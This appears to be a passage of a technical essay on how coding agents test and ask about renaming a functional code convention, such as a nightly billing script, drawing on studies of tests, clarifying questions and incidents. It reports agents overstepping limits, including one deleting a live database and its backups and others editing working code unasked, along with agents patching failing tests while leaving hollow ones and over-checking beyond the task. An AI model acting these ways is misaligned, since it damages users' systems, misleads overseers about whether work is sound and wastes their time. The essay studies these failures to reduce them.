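The agent should compare the list of tests that ran in the same way. If the rename stops pytest from finding a test file, fewer tests run, and those can all still pass. The agent should compare the tests' names and not just the total, because if it has added three tests of its own, the total won't change when three others stop running.

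### Recording what the program does now

A characterization test records a program's present behaviour, whether or not that behaviour is correct. In *Characterization Testing*, Feathers demonstrates the method on a function called `formatText`, which seems to strip HTML tags from text. He writes a test that expects the function to return `null` for the input `plain text`. The test fails, and the error message shows that the function returned `plain text`. He pastes this value into the test, which now passes, and renames the test to describe what he has learned.

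The deliberately wrong expectation is part of Feathers's recipe, and it shows the programmer that the test can fail. *Empirical characterization testing* (2025), a post on the programming blog ploeh, emphasizes this step.

These tests are most useful when the behaviour is odd. Given `<b>Total</b> due`, Feathers's function returns `Totaldue`, because it skips one character too many after the closing tag. Another program may already be searching for `Totaldue` and so depend on this apparent bug. Early in his career, Feathers fixed a bug and then heard complaints from users who had relied on it. He suggests keeping the test that records a behaviour if nobody has established that the behaviour is wrong.

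The agent could run the invoice script on a few sample customers, with email switched off, and save the invoices. Repeating the run after the rename should produce identical files. Identical files would show that the script still works when it is run, but not whether anything still starts it.

A trial change depends on checking what should stay unchanged, and agents often write tests that are too weak for this. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) asked agents to write tests for existing code, then disabled the code and reran the tests to see whether they failed. The best agent fully completed about 44% of the 90 tasks. The agents' tests mostly covered what a function should do, and rarely what it shouldn't do or what should stay unchanged.

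One task involved a function that processes incoming email in paperless-ngx, a document manager. GPT-5.4 tested a case in which the program had already seen every message and should do nothing. The test therefore also passed when the function did nothing. A better test would use unread messages and check that the function marks them as read. An agent can catch this mistake by disabling the relevant code in its copy and checking whether its characterization tests fail.

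### Keeping the old name and watching for use

No test in the copy can find a consumer on another machine. If one might exist, the agent can propose keeping the old name as an alias and logging each use of it. This happens in the real project, so it needs the developer's agreement.

In the billing folder, `invoices_nightly.py` could become a short script that writes a line to a log and then runs `send_invoices.py`. At two in the morning, the server would run this script and the invoices would go out as usual. The next day, the log would show that something still uses the old name, and at what time.

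An alias can cause trouble when the consumer looks for names that match a pattern. If the agent had chosen `send_invoices_nightly.py` as the new name, the server would run both files, and every customer could receive two invoices.

Some aliases work only for certain consumers. When somebody renames a branch (a separate line of work in a Git repository), GitHub redirects web links that contain the old name. However, it doesn't redirect links to raw files, or `git pull` commands that ask for the old branch, according to GitHub's *Renaming a branch*. Automated workflows that use an action published from that branch will also break if they refer to the branch by its old name, and counting redirected web links would not detect those workflows.

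People may keep using an old name even after years of notice. Setuptools, a tool for packaging Python programs, used to accept both `description-file` and `description_file` in a project's settings. Its code had checked for the hyphenated form since 2021, and version 78.0.1 began to reject it in March 2025. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Setuptools 78.0.1 breaking package installation* (2025) reports that many packages could then no longer be installed, particularly old or unmaintained ones. The next version postponed the change. An unmaintained package has nobody to act on a warning, so a record of actual use is better evidence of whether an old name is still needed than the time since the warning.

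### What a clean run is worth

Suppose an agent estimates that a convention has a 30% chance of being functional and that the tests would catch a break 60% of the time. It breaks the convention in its copy, and every test passes.

Out of 100 conventions like this one, 30 are functional, and the tests miss the break in 12 of those. The other 70 also produce clean runs, because nothing depends on them. That makes 82 clean runs, of which 12 involve a functional convention, so the chance has fallen from 30% to about 15%. This is an application of Bayes' rule. If p is the chance before the trial and c is the share of breaks that the tests would catch, then

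p(functional | clean run) = p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + 1 − p)

The formula assumes that breaking a convention nobody relies on never makes a test fail.

If the tests would catch only 10% of breaks, they miss 27 of the 30, and the chance after a clean run is 27 out of 97, or about 28%, so the agent has learned almost nothing. The relevant catch rate is for this particular kind of break. A suite may be excellent at detecting wrong invoice totals but unable to detect that a server has stopped running the script.

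Running the same tests again doesn't help, because they would miss the same break, but a different kind of check can. Suppose the agent estimates a 28% chance that some consumer still depends on the old name. The team keeps the old name as an alias for a week and logs each use. If any such consumer would have a 90% chance of using the old name that week, an empty log lowers the estimate to about 4%. Whether that is low enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do.

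### How much test suites miss

Nobody seems to have measured how often tests catch a broken convention, but researchers have measured this for broken code. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) had six models rewrite short Python programs to make them simpler or faster. They then used differential fuzzing, in which a tool generates many inputs (here 1,000 or 2,000 per program), runs the old and new versions on each, and compares the outputs.

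Of the 3,538 rewrites that could be compared, 933 changed the program's behaviour, and 202 of those passed every existing test. The tests caught about 78% of the changes, which would lower the 30% in the example to about 8%. More tests didn't obviously help. The tests missed 22.4% of the changes in a collection with about 21 tests per program and 21.7% in a collection with three, although the programs with more tests were also more complex.

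The models were old, including GPT-4o, but the catch rate depends more on the tests than on the models. Tests would probably catch a smaller share of broken conventions, because the tests in this study were written for the code that changed, while whatever relies on a convention is often somewhere else. The public tool *DIFUZZI* (2026) now automates much of the work of comparing two versions this way. It can help an agent check a rewritten function, but it won't detect that a scheduled job no longer finds a file.

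Well-tested projects also have gaps in their tests. In *Beyond Coverage and Kill Scores*, Paul and Holmes (2026) used a language model to list the behaviours that a developer would expect from 8,922 documented methods in ten popular Java libraries, and to check which of them the tests covered. They estimate that at least 17.5% had no test. The share ranged from 6.6% to 29.3% across the libraries. Human reviewers confirmed only about three-quarters of the gaps in one sample, but the estimate allows for the model's mistakes.

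Perfect scores on the usual measures of test quality didn't rule out these gaps. Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that the tests run, and 38.2% of methods with 100% line coverage still had at least one untested behaviour. A stricter measure, the mutation score, is the share of deliberately planted faults that the tests detect. Of the methods with a perfect mutation score, 29.6% had a gap.

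One of these methods, `emptyArray`, returns an empty list. Its documentation leads developers to expect the same list every time, and a program might rely on this when checking whether two lists are the same object. The only test runs every line of the method but checks just that the list is empty. If an agent tidied the method to create a new list on each call, the test would still pass.

Paul and Holmes studied only documented methods. A functional convention often has no documentation, so developers are even less likely to have written a test for it.

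Tests can also go out of date without failing. Shang and colleagues found that agents were much worse at spotting these tests than broken ones. They measured this with F1, which is high only if an agent finds most of the affected tests and makes few wrong picks. Across seven combinations of agent and model, F1 averaged about 60% for tests that failed after the code changed, and about 36% for tests that still passed but did not properly check the new behaviour.

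In the jsoup case, a test called `unwrap` removed all line breaks from the output before comparing it with the expected text, so it passed whether or not the indentation was right. Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode all repaired the failing tests and left this one unchanged. Shang and colleagues attribute this to a loop in which agents run the tests, fix whatever fails and stop when everything passes.

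During a trial change, an agent with this habit may repair a failing test and so discard the evidence it was looking for. It may also trust a test that could never have failed, like `unwrap`. Comparing the program's raw output before and after the change would show the difference in indentation that `unwrap` hides.

### Rare events and lasting damage

Some failures depend on timing. An agent could delete the line that sorts accounts in `refunds.py` and run the script a hundred times without a deadlock if the charges script isn't running at the same time. For a convention like this, reading the code and its history is more useful than a trial.

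Some functions are needed only at certain times of the month or year. Before moving to the cloud, engineers at Microsoft often didn't know who owned a server, so they turned it off and waited to see whether anyone complained. They called this a "Scream Test". Microsoft's *Moving from a 'Scream Test' to holistic lifecycle management* reports that about 15% of the machines turned out to be unused. It also mentions machines that people needed for only a few days a month or at busy times of year. A system administrator writing for Red Hat describes a version that disconnects a system for two weeks. A job that runs once a quarter has less than a one-in-six chance of falling within that period.

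A scream test also works only if someone notices the failure. Nobody at the billing company noticed the missing invoices for weeks, so two weeks without complaints would not have been evidence that the rename was safe.

Online services sometimes use brownouts, which are short planned outages before a permanent one. GitHub (2026) scheduled brownouts on July 16 and 23 before it retired its GitHub Models service on July 30. Requests returned errors during these outages, which gave customers a chance to find software that still used the service. Thryv, which is retiring an old interface, tells customers that its brownouts are meant to help them find such dependencies. Brownouts are better than aliases at finding software whose owners ignore warnings, but they interrupt real work, so whoever runs the service should decide whether to hold one.

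Deleting a copy of the code doesn't undo what the code did while it ran. If the copy connects to the company's real database, a trial that renames a column breaks every other program that uses it. If the trial deletes data, Git can't bring it back. A characterization test of the invoice script could send real invoices. The copy should therefore have its own database with sample data, and it should not have working passwords for outside services.

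In November 2022, a one-letter typo in a configuration file at Zalando, an online fashion retailer, changed the setting `metadata` to `metadpata`. The tool that read the file used `metadata` to identify the company's cloud accounts. It found none, treated this as an instruction to close them all, and began deleting the records that connect web addresses to servers. The shop went offline, and most engineers lost access to the tools they needed to repair it. Correcting the typo couldn't restore the records, so staff had to recreate them by hand, which took a few hours.

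*Tale of 'metadpata'* (Ocytko and Roccia, 2024) describes how Zalando changed the way it deletes accounts and updates infrastructure. Before deleting an account, the company now disconnects it from the network for a week, and can reconnect it if something turns out to need it. It applies infrastructure changes to test accounts before the live shop, and automatically previews the effects of proposed changes. If a tool offers this kind of preview, an agent can check what a rename would delete before applying it.

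## When an agent should ask first

An agent can search a project's history, read its instruction file and run a trial change, and still not know whether a convention is functional. It then has to change the convention, leave it alone or ask somebody. Asking interrupts someone and may delay the work, but that person may know about something the agent can't see, such as the billing company's server.

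### Comparing the three options

Let p be the chance that the convention is functional, b the benefit of changing it, L the loss if the change breaks something, and c the time lost by asking. Minutes of the developers' time can serve as the unit for b, L and c.

If the agent makes the change, it gains b but loses L with probability p. If it leaves the convention alone, it gains and loses nothing. If it asks and gets a reliable answer, it makes the change only when the convention isn't functional, so it gains b with probability 1 − p and pays c either way. On average, the options are worth:

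- change: b − pL
- leave alone: 0
- ask: (1 − p)b − c

Suppose that p is 0.146, the chance that remained after a clean test run in the earlier example, and that a question takes two minutes.

| b | L | Change | Leave alone | Ask | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | −6.30 | 0 | −1.15 | Leave alone |
| 5 | 50 | −2.30 | 0 | 2.27 | Ask |
| 5 | 15 | 2.81 | 0 | 2.27 | Change |

In the first row, a tidier name is worth less than the time it takes to answer a question about it, so asking isn't worthwhile whatever the answer is. In the second, the change is worth making if it is safe, but too risky to make without knowing. In the third, a mistake would take only 15 minutes to fix, and asking would take slightly more time than it would save on average.

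The agent needs only a rough estimate of p. Asking is better than leaving the convention alone when (1 − p)b is greater than c, and better than changing it when p(L − b) is greater than c. With the numbers in the second row, asking is the best option for any p between about 4% and 60%. Above 60%, the answer will probably be to leave the convention alone, which the agent can do without asking.

For the invoice script, L is far higher than 50. If sorting out weeks of missing invoices would take 3,000 minutes, asking is better than renaming the script unless p is below about 0.07%. A test run can't justify that much confidence when the thing that might break is on another machine.

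### When the answer isn't reliable

The developer may not know the answer. Suppose they know it with probability k and otherwise admit that they don't. After an "I don't know", the agent in the second row would leave the name alone, so asking would be worth 4.27k − 2, which is positive only if k is above about 47%. A developer who joined last month and has never seen the server may well fall below that, so it matters whom the agent asks.

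Asking takes more time when the answer is late. If waiting raised c from two minutes to five, leaving the name alone would become the best option in the second row. The agent can lose less time by doing other work while it waits. In an unattended run, where nobody will answer, it can leave the name alone and mention the open question in its summary.

A person may also approve a change without reading the question properly. Suppose this happens with probability r, and the person otherwise answers correctly. In the second row, asking becomes worse than leaving the name alone once r exceeds about 35%. If L were 1,000, the limit would be under 2%. A larger L makes a careful answer more valuable, but it also lowers the limit on r.

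*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang et al., 2026) cites an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. This doesn't show how many prompts people read, since most of the requests may have been harmless. But someone who has just approved 20 harmless commands may well approve a rename out of habit. An agent that needs information should ask for it in a separate message rather than rely on a prompt that offers only "allow" or "deny".

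### Agents that act too readily

Ji and colleagues gave Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode 69 routine jobs, such as deleting an old branch, and worded each in 32 ways. The wordings varied in how clearly they stated the action, how exactly they identified the target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread through a shared or live system. When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than they should have in 55.8 to 67.8% of runs, depending on the agent and model.

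The agents' actions were much less accurate when the target was vague. But signs that a mistake could spread barely reduced their willingness to act, so they gave little weight to L in the calculation. The percentages aren't everyday error rates, because the researchers deliberately left most requests incomplete and turned off the prompts that let a user approve each action.

Agents seem to consider how much a question would burden the person answering it. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and Denton, 2026) removed information from long tasks and varied who could supply it, from a readily available supervisor to a busy executive. When the burden was greater, agents asked fewer questions and gained more from each one. Few models struck a good balance overall. Some often asked needless questions, and those that didn't were much more likely to go ahead on a wrong assumption.

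Agents also have trouble leaving code alone. Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act*, gave agents 200 reports of already-fixed bugs in Python projects. The agents edited the working code anyway in 35 to 65% of cases. Telling them to reproduce the bug first didn't help. One model, GPT-5.4 mini, left the code alone in 60.5% of cases with no special instruction and 47.5% with that one. When the instruction also said that the agent could stop if there was nothing to fix, its rate rose to 88.5%.

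The improved instruction made GPT-5.4 mini more likely to wrongly do nothing when an earlier patch had only partly fixed a bug. The rate of this error rose from 77% to 94%. Agents told to leave unexplained conventions alone may similarly stop making changes the project needs.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which draws on 500,000 sessions, found that in everyday use Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Cosmic, a software vendor, reports that on the most complex tasks Claude Code asked for clarification in 16.4% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), while users interrupted it in 7.1%.

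Claude Code most often stopped itself to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops). It stopped to clarify a vague request in 13% of cases and to get approval before acting in 11%. Anthropic cautions that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments. Complexity is also a poor guide to risk. The billing agent was renaming one script, which is about as simple as a task can be, and Claude Code asks least on the simplest tasks.

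### How well agents choose their questions

Researchers usually study clarifying questions by taking a clear task, removing some of the information and letting the agent ask for it. Edwards and Schuster (2026) did this in *Ask or Assume?* with real bug reports and feature requests. An agent that could ask questions while it worked completed 61.2% of the tasks. When a second agent watched for missing information and decided when to ask, the rate rose to 69.4%.

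*Ask or Assume?* also tested agents working without questions, according to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), a summary of the research. An agent that couldn't ask completed 54.8% of the tasks with incomplete descriptions, and one given the full descriptions completed 70.4%, so the pair of agents made up nearly all of the difference. The pair asked questions on 69% of the tasks. On the rest, it did about as well as the agent that couldn't ask, which suggests it was right not to ask.

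The single agent asked 44% of its questions late in the work, when it had probably already committed to an approach, while the pair asked most of theirs in the early and middle stages. Asking more questions didn't produce better results. The pair asked nearly nine questions per task with Kimi K2.6 and about three with Claude Sonnet 4.5, but completed the same share of tasks with both models.

*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eleven agents on 2,250 programming problems. Each problem lacked its goal or a technical requirement, or had a vague term in place of a precise one. Claude Opus 4.1 was the best at working out what the user wanted, covering about 75% of the key points over a whole conversation. GPT-5-Coder took 1.5 turns on average to obtain a missing requirement, while Qwen2.5-Coder took 2.4. Reviewers kept only problems that nobody could solve without making assumptions, so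 asking was always the right choice. The test therefore measures how well agents ask questions, but it can't show whether they can tell when they should ask.

*CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) chooses which questions to ask by checking whether the answer would make a difference. A model first lists possible questions about a request, each with two plausible answers. It discards questions that are irrelevant or already answered in the request. For each remaining question, it writes three programs based on one answer and three based on the other, then runs all six on the same inputs.

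The question is kept only if the two groups of programs give different results on at least one input. At least two of the three programs in each group must agree on the result, so that a bug in a single program doesn't count as a difference. The model then asks up to five of the remaining questions, one at a time, and skips any that earlier answers have made unnecessary.

Fang and colleagues tested this on 419 unclear programming tasks and 80 clear ones, with four models. On average, CONTRA asked 38% of the questions that were needed, and 45% of the questions it asked were needed. When the models decided for themselves whether to ask, the figures were 19% and 42%. The resulting programs were only slightly better. With GPT-5.5, the share of unclear tasks solved rose from 62.5% to 64.6%.

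CONTRA's test would reject the most important question in the billing folder. The invoice script produces the same invoices whether it is named `invoices_nightly.py` or `send_invoices.py`, so programs written for either answer would behave identically on every input, and the difference would appear only on the server. For a convention, an agent should instead consider whether different answers would change its actions.

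Fang and colleagues also built a plugin for Claude Code that reviews the agent's work afterwards and lists choices the request didn't settle. On 40 tasks, it listed 262 such choices, 116 of which were missing from the agent's own account. The list doesn't interrupt anyone during the work, and it suits changes that are easy to undo. It would have helped the billing company only if it had mentioned the dropped ending and someone had read it before two in the morning.

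A question is also useful only if the person can answer it. When Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) removed information from GitHub issues, an agent's success rate fell from 43.8% to 23.7%. Details of the error appeared to matter most, followed by guidance on how to write the fix, though the differences between the kinds of information could be due to chance.

The researchers then compared questions that the full issue answered with questions it didn't. People reporting a bug can usually answer "Which Python version?" but not "What is the optimal version?", and they can share an error message more easily than they can describe a program's internal state. The researchers trained a small model to ask about important details that a user was likely to know. The agent solved 36.8% of the tasks with the small model's questions and 35.6% with GPT-5's, and the small model asked fewer questions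 per task (3.0 versus 5.1). When the researchers left answerability out of the training, success fell to 24.4%, barely above the 22.4% the agent achieved without any questions.

Even with the full training, the issue contained answers to only about 37% of the model's questions. If k were that low in the second row of the table, leaving the name alone would be better than asking. The comparison is rough because a real user may know either more or less than the issue contains.

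Agents can also misunderstand the answers they get. *SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 tasks based on freelance jobs that each paid at least $4,000. An agent questioned a simulated client before writing any code. One copy of the agent then built the software, while another took a quiz on what the client wanted. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on the quiz, but its software passed all the tests in only 67 of the 100 tasks. Across nine models, the two scores had a correlation of 0.89, though this may only mean that stronger models are better at both.

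In most of these studies, the request was unclear and somebody knew the missing information. A request that affects an unexplained convention can be clear, as "make the names consistent" was, and the person who made it may not know about the server either. An agent could therefore do well on all of these tests and still not notice that `_nightly` was worth asking about.

### Checks that make no difference

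An agent can also be too cautious. *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested four recent models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, on small jobs such as running a test or making an edit and verifying it. Depending on the model, the agents did more than the task needed in 64 to 98% of runs when the instructions didn't specify how much to check, and in 3 to 21% when they did.

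Luo and colleagues use the term "silent fork" for a point where an agent's possible next actions all lead to the same outcome but some are excessive. For example, after a requested test has passed, the agent can finish, run the test again or run the whole suite. The extra checks had almost no effect on the success rate, which was between 98.8% and 100% with or without them, but runs that included them typically took about 1.5 times as long.

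This explains why training doesn't remove the habit. In outcome-based training, a program scores each finished run, often just by whether the task succeeded, and training makes actions that led to above-average scores more likely. At a silent fork, every action leads to the same average score, so training leaves their probabilities unchanged.

After 12 rounds of training that gave credit only to runs that succeeded with no excess checks, the agents over-checked as often as before. The training relied on score differences between several attempts at the same task, but in 71% of the groups where the instructions left the amount of checking open, every attempt received the same score. Comparing a reasonable and an excessive action at the point where they diverged worked better. This lowered a small model's rate of excess from 70.3% to 58.9% and its median running time from 143 seconds to 90.

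In an earlier experiment, training only against excess led agents to skip a check that the user had requested in up to 11.9% of runs on one set of tasks. Adding examples of that opposite mistake solved the problem. A developer who trains agents to ask fewer questions should probably expect the same side effect and guard against it the same way.

Much of the excess checking was running the full test suite, which is often the right thing to do after a rename. Luo and colleagues left out tasks where the right amount of checking depends on how much harm a failure would do, and changing a convention with a suspected function is such a task. They also studied tests and other checks, not questions to a user.

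An agent trained only on whether it succeeds may not learn when to ask. A needless question usually leaves the outcome unchanged, so the score doesn't discourage it. A valuable question can also leave the score unchanged. All the billing company's tests pass whether the agent asks about `_nightly` or silently drops it, so training on those tests would give an agent no reason to ask.

### When asking is worth the interruption

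The risk of silent failure is a strong reason to ask, because the damage continues until somebody notices it, and a clean trial run is little evidence against it. Another good reason is that something outside the repository might depend on the convention. More searching in the repository won't reveal this, but a person may be able to check by looking at one server.

Agents should also ask before doing anything irreversible. In a 2026 incident that Ji and colleagues describe, an agent reportedly working on a test environment at the company PocketOS deleted the live database and its backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on it. Asking before every such action might not interrupt people often, since Claude classified only 0.8% of the actions in Anthropic's sample of nearly a million agent actions as irreversible. However, an agent can't rely on the action alone to recognise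 the danger. Renaming a file is easy to undo, but if a billing script depended on the old name, restoring it won't send the invoices that customers should have received weeks ago.

An agent should also ask first when signals contradict each other, especially when the history doesn't show which is out of date. In Xu and Wu's experiment, Codex CLI made rewrites to match an outdated instruction file, and one question could have prevented each of them.

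An agent usually doesn't need to ask when a mistake would cause an immediate error and take a minute to undo, or when it can find the answer itself. In tests with GPT-5-mini, the share of useful questions fell from 36% to 26% when Fang and colleagues turned off the step that discards questions already answered in the request. An agent investigating a convention should likewise check the project's history and instruction file before asking someone.

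### A poor question and a good one

The billing agent could have asked:

```
Can I rename invoices_nightly.py to send_invoices.py for consistency?
```

The developer has just requested consistent names and will probably say yes. The question doesn't indicate that the ending might matter, so the answer wouldn't show whether the developer had thought about the server. Asking "Will this break anything?" wouldn't be much better, because the developer would have to work out what to look for.

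A better question uses what the agent has already found:

```
Does anything outside this repository select files by the ending _nightly.py,
such as a scheduled job on a server?

Two scripts with unrelated jobs share this ending. A single commit added it to both scripts two years ago, with no stated reason. Nothing in this repository uses it, and the tests pass without it, but they don't cover other machines.

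If yes, I'll use the name send_invoices_nightly.py.
If no, I'll use send_invoices.py.
If you're not sure, who manages the billing server?
I won't rename the file until I have an answer.
```

This question asks about a fact that somebody can check, and each answer leads to a different action. The evidence gives the developer a reason to take the question seriously and saves them from repeating the agent's search. A developer who doesn't know the answer can still name someone who might.

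The second question is also safer if the developer answers carelessly, because an unthinking "yes" keeps the ending, whereas the same reply to the first question stops the invoices. If the developer replies only "go ahead", that doesn't answer the second question, so the agent should ask again or leave the file alone.

Once someone confirms that the server uses the ending, the agent can offer to record this in the instruction file. Recording the answer makes the question more worthwhile than the table indicates, because every later agent working in the folder can use it without interrupting anyone.
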